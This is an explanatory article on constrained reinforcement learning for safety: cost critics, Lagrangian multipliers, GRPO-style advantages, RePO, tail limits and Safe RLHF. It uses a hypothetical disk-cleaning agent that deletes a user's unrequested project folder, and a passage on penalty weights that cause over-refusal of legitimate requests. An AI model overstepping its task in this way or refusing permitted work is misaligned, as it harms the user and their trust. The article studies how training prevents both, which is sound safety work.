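# Enforcing safety constraints in reinforcement learning: cost critics, risk-scaled advantages and batch composition

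## What a safety constraint adds to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score for what it did, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and to turn language models into assistants and agents. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score for harm or rule-breaking and sets a limit on it. The aim is to raise the first score as far as possible while keeping the second under its limit. The mathematical form is decades old, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. Many of the methods come from simulated robotics.

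The second score matters in cases like the following. A user asks a software agent that can run any command on the machine to free some disk space. During training, the agent produces four responses. Response A clears caches and temporary files and also deletes an old project folder that the user never mentioned. B clears only the caches and temporary files, C only empties the trash, and D removes a few old logs.

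### Reward, value and advantage

The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible action or response. A *rollout* is one sample from the policy, either a single response or a whole sequence of actions from the request to the end of the task. The *reward* is the number that scores a rollout. For the disk agent, the reward is the share of the requested space that a response frees: 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D.

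An agent that works in many steps may collect a reward at each of them. The *return* adds these up from a given step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1 because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the aim is to optimise the whole response rather than each token (a word or piece of a word). When the only reward comes at the end, as in the disk example, the return then equals that reward.

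The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from situation s if the policy stays the same. If the policy picks each of the four responses a quarter of the time, the disk request has a value of 0.6, the average of the four rewards. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action does than the baseline V(s). The four responses have advantages of +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4.

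Training uses these numbers through the *policy gradient*, which averages the following product over the sampled actions:

Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The second factor is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make action aₜ more likely. The advantage sets the sign and size of the move. Raw rewards would also work in principle, but the update would then push even D upwards, though less than the others, and the estimate would be much noisier. Subtracting the baseline removes some of the noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

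So far the calculation does not account for the project folder. A is the best of the four responses, so the update makes it more likely.

### PPO and GRPO

Collecting rollouts takes a lot of time and computation, which is a reason to take several gradient steps on each *batch*, meaning all the rollouts gathered for an update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits these changes using the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ε is often 0.2. For example, response B has a positive advantage and starts at a probability of 0.25. Once its probability reaches 0.30, ρ is 1.2, and raising it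 further doesn't increase the objective on this batch. For D, which has a negative advantage, lowering the probability below 0.20 brings no further increase. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without clipping. PPO usually computes its advantages with a learned value function.

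Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes that value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons. The value function is typically another model about as large as the policy, and an accurate value for every earlier token is hard to learn because a language model usually gets its reward only at the last token. GRPO instead samples a *group* of responses to the same prompt, uses their average reward as the baseline, and divides by their standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r). In the disk example the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Some later variants skip the division and keep the centred values of +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds to the loss a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. In its basic form, it gives every token of a response the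 same advantage, so if response A consists of forty harmless commands and one bad one, the bad command gets the same advantage as the others.

### A second number and a limit

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such transition. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more *costs* and a limit for each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a cost exactly as one defines a reward, as a function from transitions to numbers, and give it its own return, value function and advantage. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. With a single cost and a *budget* d, the problem is:

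maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

For the disk agent, let the cost be 1 if a response deletes files that the user did not ask it to touch, and 0 otherwise. Response A then has a cost of 1, and B, C and D have a cost of 0. The average of such an *indicator cost* is a violation rate, which makes the budget easy to interpret. A policy that picks each response equally often has J_C = 0.25.

When d is 0.1, the best policy within the budget for these four responses gives B nine times in ten and A the tenth time, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.82. As long as breaking the rule earns reward, the best policy uses the whole budget. An operator who wants no unrequested deletions has to set d = 0 and accept a reward of 0.80. The limit also holds only on average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns that an expected budget does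 not guarantee safety on individual trajectories. At d = 0.1, the disk agent still deletes someone's folder one time in ten.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

A simpler idea is to run ordinary reinforcement learning on reward − λ × cost, where λ is a fixed weight. This takes the project folder into account, but it isn't equivalent to a safety constraint.

The weight λ sets how much reward an unrequested deletion cancels. At λ = 0.5, one deletion cancels the reward for freeing half of the requested disk space. Response A, which deletes the folder, earns 0.2 more reward than response B, so the best policy always answers with A when λ is below 0.2 and never does when λ is above it. At 0.2, every mixture of the two responses scores the same, so no fixed weight singles out the policy that deletes one time in ten.

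With many prompts the jump smooths out, because the gain from breaking the rule differs between tasks. A fixed λ then suppresses the violations that gain less than λ and keeps those that gain more. The resulting violation rate depends on the mix of tasks and the scale of the rewards, rather than on a chosen target. For example, doubling all the rewards moves the switching point from 0.2 to 0.4.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports this sort of dependence in simulated robots. The penalty had to be larger to meet the constraint in domains where the agent attained a high return. Returns also grow during training, so a penalty weight large enough for the end of training may be so large at the start that the agent learns only to avoid cost and gets stuck there.

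Penalising only the excess over the budget brings d into the formula, but the policy can still exceed the budget. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimization, notes that a smooth penalty, such as a squared one, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. In the disk example, if p is the share of A in a mixture of A and B, the expected reward is 0.8 + 0.2p. Subtracting k(p − 0.1)² whenever p exceeds 0.1 puts the maximum at p = 0.1 + 0.1/k. With k = 1 the policy breaks the rule 20% of the time, twice the budget; with k = 10 the rate is 11%, and with k = 100 it is 10.1%. The excess shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero, and very large coefficients make gradients noisier and policies overly cautious.

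A fixed penalty is still appropriate when the harm has a known price in the same currency as the reward, such as the cost of restoring a file from backup. The operator then knows the exchange rate, and any budget would be arbitrary. For most safety requirements, the operator knows the budget better than the exchange rate. They can say how often an agent may delete the wrong files, but would struggle to say how many gigabytes one such deletion is worth.

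### The Lagrangian

The usual way to train against a budget keeps the weighted penalty and lets the weight move. It starts from the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

This can be read as a game between two players, one trying to raise L and the other trying to lower it. The first player changes the policy π and treats λ as fixed. The term λd is then a constant, so the task is ordinary reinforcement learning on reward minus λ times cost. The second player changes only the *multiplier* λ. To lower L, it raises λ when the policy is over budget, because the bracket is then positive, and reduces λ, to zero if necessary, when the policy is under budget and the bracket is negative. In practice, training alternates between the two, with a small change to λ after each policy update.

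The constant λd is easy to omit. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, writes the objective as J_R − λJ_C. The omission makes no difference to the policy, but if λ were updated from this objective, any cost above zero would be a reason to raise it. The update rule that OmniSafe gives for λ does compare the cost with d, so the error affects only the written objective.

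Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. Unlike with a fixed penalty, the operator sets a limit on J_C, and training looks for the multiplier that enforces it. This works smoothly because J_C has the same form as J_R. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the values. The same holds for advantages, so the policy update can replace A_R with A_R − λA_C and needs no other change.

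*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested whether an adaptive penalty weight does better than a well-chosen fixed one. Han used a form of GRPO to train a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to decline harmful requests. Without a budget, the trained policy gave harmful help on 12.2% of held-out adversarial prompts. With a 10% budget on harmful help, the multiplier, which sets the penalty weight, rose to 2.0 and then settled at about 1.42, and the policy ended at 7.6%. Han then repeated the training with fixed weights. A weight of 2 gave 8.1%, about as good as the budget, but a weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, hardly different from no penalty. The final multiplier was therefore a poor choice for a fixed weight, and the higher weight earlier in the adaptive run seems to have mattered. The fixed weight of 2 also worked less well when Han replaced the model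 that scores the responses. It gave 9.7%, while a budget with a recalibrated scorer gave 7.1%.

The fixed-weight runs used a single random seed, and results can vary a lot between seeds. Across three seeds, the budget cut harm by 5.7, 4.6 and 0.2 percentage points. The comparison supports the modest claim that a suitable fixed weight exists but is hard to know in advance. It does not show that a budget always does better. Setting a budget also doesn't guarantee that training will meet it. With a tighter budget of 5%, the harm rate on training prompts, as measured by the scorer, was still 9% when the run ended.

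### The four responses with the cost included

The disk agent's four responses have an average cost of 0.25, so the cost advantage is +0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others. A positive cost advantage means more harm than the baseline, which is why it is subtracted in A_R − λA_C.

| Response | Reward | Cost | A_R | A_C | Combined, λ = 0.5 | Combined, λ = 1 | Combined, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
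| A: caches, temporary files and the project folder | 1.0 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.75 | +0.025 | −0.35 | −1.1 |
| B: caches and temporary files | 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.25 | +0.325 | +0.45 | +0.7 |
| C: trash only | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.25 | −0.075 | +0.05 | +0.3 |
| D: a few old logs | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.275 | −0.15 | +0.1 |

Response A has a combined advantage of 0.4 − 0.75λ, which reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.53. Below that weight, the update still reinforces deleting the project folder. This threshold is higher than the earlier figure of 0.2, above which B is the better response, because the advantage compares A with the group average rather than with B, and C and D lower that average. As training makes C and D rarer, the average rises and the threshold for A falls towards 0.2. At a weight of 0.4, for example, the agent would therefore first learn to delete folders somewhat more often and only later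 learn to stop.

Large weights have a different side effect. At λ = 2, even D gets a positive advantage, although it frees almost no space, because its harmlessness outweighs its unhelpfulness. B still gets the largest advantage. But in a group without a B, where every harmless response is also unhelpful, the same weighting rewards responses that do almost nothing. This is one way training can cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

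### Four ways to bring the cost into the update

In the example, the cost advantages could be calculated directly from a known cost and four responses to one prompt. Training an agent that takes hundreds of steps also requires a way to tell which steps led to the harm, and training a language model requires a way to recognise harm. The methods differ mainly in how they meet these two needs.

*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian, the standard baseline in simulated control, as learning separate value functions for reward and cost. The value function for cost is the *cost critic*. Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method for language models, must first learn the cost itself from pairs of responses in which the less safe one is labelled. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the memory and computation needed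 to train that framework's three models (reward model, cost model and policy). A group-relative method needs no critic because it compares costs within the group, as in the table above. Han used an existing model as the scorer and needed about 200 labelled responses per question to correct its average. A *risk-scaled advantage* is one that has been multiplied, masked or replaced according to an estimate of how risky an action or response is. A *supervised safety signal* comes from training directly on safety labels or safe examples, alongside the reinforcement learning objective.

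| Way to bring in the cost | What it must learn | What labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | A value function for future cost, plus a cost model where no rule or sensor measures the cost | A cost for each step or response; in Safe RLHF, pairs with the less safe response marked |
| Group-relative cost | No critic; a scorer only if no existing one will do | A cost for every response in the group, and a few hundred labels if the scorer's average is off |
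| Risk-scaled advantage | A risk estimate, unless a rule supplies it | A risk score or label for each action or response |
| Supervised safety signal | A small classifier, or the policy itself through an extra loss | Safe and unsafe labels, or examples of safe responses |

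## Defining the cost and choosing the kind of limit

The disk example used an indicator cost and a limit on its average. Choosing a different cost or kind of limit can change whether the same behaviour satisfies the constraint. Suppose the disk agent handles ten requests, and the numbers of files it deletes without being asked are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 and 60.

### What the budget measures

An indicator cost marks six of these ten runs as violations, a rate of 60%. A *graded* cost, such as the number of files lost, averages 9 files per run. Preventing the four small accidents would cut the violation rate to 20% but the average loss only to 8 files. Preventing just the sixty-file accident would cut the average loss to 3 files but the violation rate only to 50%. The choice of cost therefore affects which accidents training most strongly discourages.

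With an indicator, the operator has to decide what counts as a violation and over what period to count it. Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, records violations at each step of an episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses Safety-Gymnasium's customary budget of 25 violations per episode, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The operator can't tell from this number how many episodes contain a violation.

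A graded cost needs a severity scale, which brings back the exchange-rate problem of the fixed penalty. If losing a project folder scores 10 and losing a useful cache scores 1, losing one folder uses as much of the budget as losing ten caches.

Free text often has no counter or sensor to supply the cost, so Safe RLHF learns a cost model that scores harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. The formula used in training converts a score c into a probability of harm, eᶜ/(1 + eᶜ), so a score of +2 corresponds to 88% and −3 to about 5%. A limit of 0 on a single response is therefore meaningful, but an average score of −12 does not correspond to any particular rate of harm.

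### Safety compensation

Negative costs let safe responses cancel out harmful ones in the mean, which can't happen with indicator costs. If one response scores −3 and another +2, their mean is −0.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 although the second response is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this *safety compensation*.

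Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost c with max(0, c) before averaging. For example, two responses with costs of −3 and 2 then have costs of 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. Averaging first and rectifying afterwards would give max(0, −0.5) = 0 and hide the harmful response. Because safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones, the rectified mean is zero only if no response is harmful. A limit of 0 on this mean therefore constrains every response to every prompt.

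RePO maximises the following objective over the policy π:

E[R − λ max(0, C)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the reward, C is the learned cost, and the last term penalises drift from the starting model. Each update goes as follows:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. Answers with a cost of zero or less contribute only PPO's clipped reward objective, L_R.
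3. Harmful answers contribute (L_R − λL_C)/(1 + λ), where L_C is the matching objective for cost. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the two groups on a similar scale.
4. The weight λ rises by a small step size times the batch mean of max(0, C), until it reaches a cap.

Steps 2 and 3 sort by the cost itself because the cost advantage can't identify harmful answers. A harmful answer that is milder than expected has a negative cost advantage. With a step size of 0.1, the two-response batch above raises λ by 0.1, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian rule would lower it by 0.05.

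Peng and colleagues trained two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF, which uses PPO-Lagrangian, and with SACPO, the method of *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024). SACPO trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other, directly on preference data. The preprint reports these results:

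| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Mean cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
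| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Under an average limit, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF has a mean cost far below the limit of 0, yet more than 9% of its answers are harmful according to the same cost model. Peng and colleagues also trained Alpaca on prompts for which it already met the average limit but gave harmful answers nearly half the time. Safe RLHF did not make it any safer on these prompts. Late in training, about a third of the answers in a Safe RLHF batch were still unsafe, compared with a few out of 128 with RePO.

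However, RePO did not come close to satisfying a limit on every response. The cost model that rated 96% and 91% of its answers safe had also supplied the training signal, and GPT-4o, judging answers to mostly different prompts, rated 28% and 31% unsafe. The size of RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF is also uncertain, because the Alpaca baselines were existing public models and RePO's policy learning rate in the Llama comparison was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. The prompts in the GPT-4o evaluation were mostly unsafe or controversial, so its safety rates give little information about over-refusal.

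### Any violation in a trajectory

A single answer needs only one cost, but an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, each with its own cost. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) points out that a limit on expected cumulative cost can allow violations in every trajectory if there are few enough of them. If each command independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, about 87% of 200-command sessions will contain at least one unsafe command.

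Chen and colleagues instead cap the probability of any violation in a trajectory at δ. This constraint is harder to train against because the usual policy gradient works with a sum of per-step costs, and "no violation at any step" is not such a sum. They derived a gradient for this probability in earlier work, and the 2023 paper adds a less noisy version.

Another option is a very strict average limit. This works because the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, an inequality given by Wachi and colleagues. To keep the probability below 5% over 200 commands, it is enough to keep the expected number below 0.05, or 0.025% per command. However, this limit can reject acceptable policies. If 2% of sessions go wrong, with ten unsafe commands in each, the expected number is 0.2, four times the limit, although the probability of a violation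 is only 2%.

In language-model training, the simplest solution is often to give the whole rollout a single cost, equal to 1 if anything in it broke the rule and 0 otherwise. The average of this cost over rollouts is the probability of a violation, so an ordinary limit on the average is enough. But the policy gets no information about which command broke the rule.

### The worst tail

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the ten disk runs, the worst 20% are the runs that lost 20 and 60 files, so CVaR₀.₂ = (20 + 60)/2 = 40. At α = 0.1, CVaR is the worst run's loss of 60, and at α = 1 it is the mean of all ten runs, which is 9. With a budget of 10 files, this agent would satisfy a limit on the mean but violate one on CVaR₀.₂.

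A related limit applies to the *value at risk*, the cost at which the tail begins, and amounts to limiting how often the cost exceeds a threshold. Two of the ten runs lost more than 10 files, and that share would be the same if the worst run had lost 600 files instead of 60, whereas CVaR₀.₂ would rise to 310. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trains against a value-at-risk limit by estimating the mean and variance of the cost and using them to bound the probability of crossing the threshold. For the ten runs, such a bound shows that the probability of losing 50 or more files is at most 16%, and the actual share is 10%.

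CVaR is useful only when costs vary in size. For an indicator cost with violation rate p, where p is at most α, CVaR is p/α. Requiring CVaR₀.₁ to be at most 0.5 is therefore the same as requiring a violation rate of at most 5%.

Tetteh and Fleming measured tail costs under standard methods with average limits. They trained five algorithms on three navigation tasks and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. The worst 10% of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. The clearest example of a policy that met the average limit but still had a high tail cost is constrained policy optimization (CPO) on a task called PointGoal1, with a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. It also earned little reward, 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

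Training directly against the tail did not fix this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint on PointGoal1, and in each case reward collapsed before the tail came within budget. In simulated locomotion with a speed limit, their own tail-based method kept CVaR within budget on every random seed in three of four tasks. But a version that penalised average cost did the same on the two of those tasks where they tested it, and ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower target also kept CVaR within budget in single-seed runs.

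They suggest that the tail can be controlled when episodes that are both safe and successful are common. On HalfCheetah, a running task, every evaluated episode of their method was safe and rewards were high. On PointButton1, a navigation task, only 7% were safe. This is plausible, but at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

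Language-model researchers also use CVaR, though they often apply it to the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a model to improve its lowest-reward responses. Bad responses may be too rare to learn from, so *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples low-reward outputs more often.

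### Average limits and zero-cost limits

The advantages of an average limit are largely practical. Every response in a batch contributes to the estimate, so the training signal changes smoothly as the policy improves. The multiplier can fall again once the policy is under budget, and the operator can choose a budget that leaves room for useful behaviour. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) limits the average cost because, it argues, enforcing a limit on every sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". RePO partly addresses this objection by averaging the positive costs instead of focusing on the largest one.

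The case for a hard limit is that some harms have no acceptable rate. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (*SB-TRPO*, 2025) give the example of robots that work near people and must not collide with them. They argue that a positive budget turns part of the safety requirement into a setting that engineers tune for each task.

SB-TRPO aims for zero cost. It builds on trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO that caps how far each update can move the policy. CPO works within a similar cap, but when the policy is over its limit and can't get back under it in one update, CPO uses the whole update to reduce cost. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. Suppose the best step for reward would raise cost by 0.2 and the best step for safety would lower it by 1.0. SB-TRPO then mixes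 21% of the first with 79% of the second, which lowers cost by 0.75.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting the cost limit of the other methods to zero. On the three easier tasks, 98 to 100% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violation. On the four harder tasks, the figure was 66 to 79%. The table shows one of the harder tasks, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal among hazards. In the reward column, any episode with a violation counts as zero.

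| Method | Episodes without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |

CPO was safer but performed very poorly at the task. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise, but about a third of its episodes still contained a violation, so it falls far short of a hard guarantee. Loosening the limit to a budget of 15 did little to help the other methods. On the easier tasks they became much less safe without gaining much reward, and on the harder tasks they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe.

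Strict feasibility is hard to train for because a cost that is never negative can't fall below a limit of zero, so the multiplier can rise but never come down. The policy may remain unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts low, or stay overcautious if it climbs too high. The usual theory behind Lagrangian training also assumes that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

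The training signal also weakens as the policy improves. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a batch of 128 rollouts has only a 12% chance of containing a violation, so most updates carry no direct evidence about the remaining harm. Under ordinary sampling, a language model cannot reach a violation rate of exactly zero, because it gives every possible token, and therefore every harmful response, some probability.

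### Choosing a limit

An average limit suits frequent, mild harms. If the disk agent sometimes clears a cache the user would rather have kept, one mistake more or less matters little, and each batch contains enough of them to estimate the rate. An indicator cost with a budget of, for example, 5% is easy to explain and check. A graded cost is better when the amount of damage matters more than the number of mistakes. Scores from a learned cost model need to be rectified or converted to an indicator before averaging, so that very safe answers don't offset harmful ones.

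A tail limit is worth considering when most runs cause little damage and a few cause a lot, as in the ten disk runs. Given Tetteh and Fleming's results, a lower average budget may be enough, so it makes sense to try that first and measure the tail. If safe runs rarely complete the task, changing the limit is unlikely to help.

Rare, catastrophic acts call for a single indicator cost per session and a target of zero. A 10% tail is too coarse for them because an act that occurs once in a thousand sessions has a CVaR₀.₁ of 0.01. Training also shouldn't be the only protection. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment, which for the disk agent could mean denying it permission to delete anything outside a list of approved folders. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against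 a deliberately pessimistic limit and then run a safety test on the finished model.

A CMDP can have several costs, so an operator can set a separate limit for each. The disk agent could have a limit of 5% for clearing useful caches and a limit of zero for deleting project folders, each with its own multiplier.

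## Training a separate cost critic

The limit sets how much total harm the policy may cause, but training also requires identifying which actions cause it. The standard tool for this in simulated control is the cost critic V_C(s), which predicts future cost from situation s, just as the value function V_R(s) predicts future reward. Its predictions are the baseline for the cost advantage A_C.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, brought cost advantages into the training of neural-network policies. CPO estimates the cost of a new policy as the cost of the current one plus the new policy's average cost advantage divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a current cost of 20 and a budget of 25, the average cost advantage can be at most 0.05. The estimate holds only for small policy changes, so CPO caps the size of each update. Each update also requires solving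 a small constrained optimisation problem, which PPO-Lagrangian avoids by turning the cost into a penalty. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, credits PPO-Lagrangian to a 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei and still uses the method as a baseline.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

An iteration usually goes as follows:

1. The policy collects a batch of rollouts, and the software records the state, action, reward and cost at every step.
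2. The multiplier λ moves up or down according to the average total cost per rollout. OmniSafe does this before it changes the policy.
3. The two critics, V_R and V_C, supply a reward advantage and a cost advantage for every step.
4. The software combines them into (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
5. The policy takes several gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective, with the combined advantage in place of the ordinary one.
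6. Both critics train on the returns observed in the batch, typically by minimising the squared error. Many implementations interleave this with step 5.

The critics that supply the advantages in step 3 have therefore learned from earlier batches.

Step 3 uses *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE). For the cost, it starts from the one-step prediction error:

δₜ = cₜ + γV_C(sₜ₊₁) − V_C(sₜ)

This is positive when a step turns out worse than the critic predicted, either because it incurred a cost or because it led to a more dangerous situation. GAE adds up the errors from step t onwards, with shrinking weights:

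A_C,t = δₜ + (γw)δₜ₊₁ + (γw)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting w ranges from 0 to 1. Most papers call it λ, the symbol also used for the multiplier. At w = 0 the advantage is the single error δₜ, which has little noise but is only as accurate as the critic. At w = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the cost observed from step t onwards minus V_C(sₜ). The reward advantage has the same form, with rewards and V_R in place of costs and V_C.

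For the disk agent's four responses, accurate critics would predict V_R = 0.6 and V_C = 0.25 for the request. The combined advantages are then:

| Response | λ = 1, before dividing | λ = 1, after dividing by 2 | λ = 10, before dividing | λ = 10, after dividing by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: also deletes the project folder | −0.35 | −0.175 | −7.1 | −0.645 |
| B: caches and temporary files | +0.45 | +0.225 | +2.7 | +0.245 |
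| C: trash only | +0.05 | +0.025 | +2.3 | +0.209 |
| D: a few old logs | −0.15 | −0.075 | +2.1 | +0.191 |

Dividing by 1 + λ turns the combination into a weighted average of A_R and −A_C. This changes the size of the update but not the sign of any combined advantage or the order of the responses. Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes the push against response A twenty times as strong without the division, but less than four times as strong with it. The division also keeps A's combined advantage from falling below −0.75, however large λ gets.

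A larger λ weakens the reward signal. The gap between B and D, which comes entirely from reward, shrinks from 0.3 at λ = 1 to 0.055 at λ = 10. A policy that stays over budget for a long time therefore learns to avoid harm but learns little about which harmless responses are useful.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied this algorithm to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two responses is better overall, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. Annotators who can give only one verdict have to decide how much each quality counts, and they will not all agree.

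Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers mark each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The crowdworkers then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Their agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

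The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C. For a pair in which response y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model's loss is:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so it teaches the model to rank responses but leaves the zero point arbitrary. The other two terms set the zero point by pushing the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Suppose y₁ is harmful and y₂ is harmless. Costs of +2 and −3 give a loss of 0.18. Adding 4 to both leaves the first term unchanged, but the harmless response now has a cost of +1 and the loss rises to 1.32.

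A budget on the cost is meaningless without this zero point. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on rankings alone, it classified only 55% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The first-round cost model, which was also trained on safety labels, reached 96% and ranked pairs more accurately (74% compared with 70%).

During reinforcement learning, both models score each finished response and assign their scores to its last token. Every token also receives a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Dai and colleagues subtract this penalty from the reward and add it to the cost, so it appears 1 + λ times in the combined objective. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ keeps the penalty at its original strength for any value of the multiplier λ.

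The procedure ran for three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B and producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the latest model generated responses, crowdworkers labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models, then ran PPO-Lagrangian. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

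Human labellers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% for Beaver-v3, the final model. Human judges also compared responses side by side, and the Elo ratings that summarise their preferences were 364 points higher for Beaver-v3 on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B.

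Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but reduced the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

The fall from 53% to 2.5% reflects three rounds of new labels, new attack prompts and further training. None of the reported comparisons removes only the cost critic, so they don't show how much it contributed. Some of the evaluation prompts were also held out from the team's own attacks, so the evaluation set was probably more like the training prompts than an outsider's would be. A public Safe RLHF model did far worse on the prompts in a later test by Peng and colleagues.

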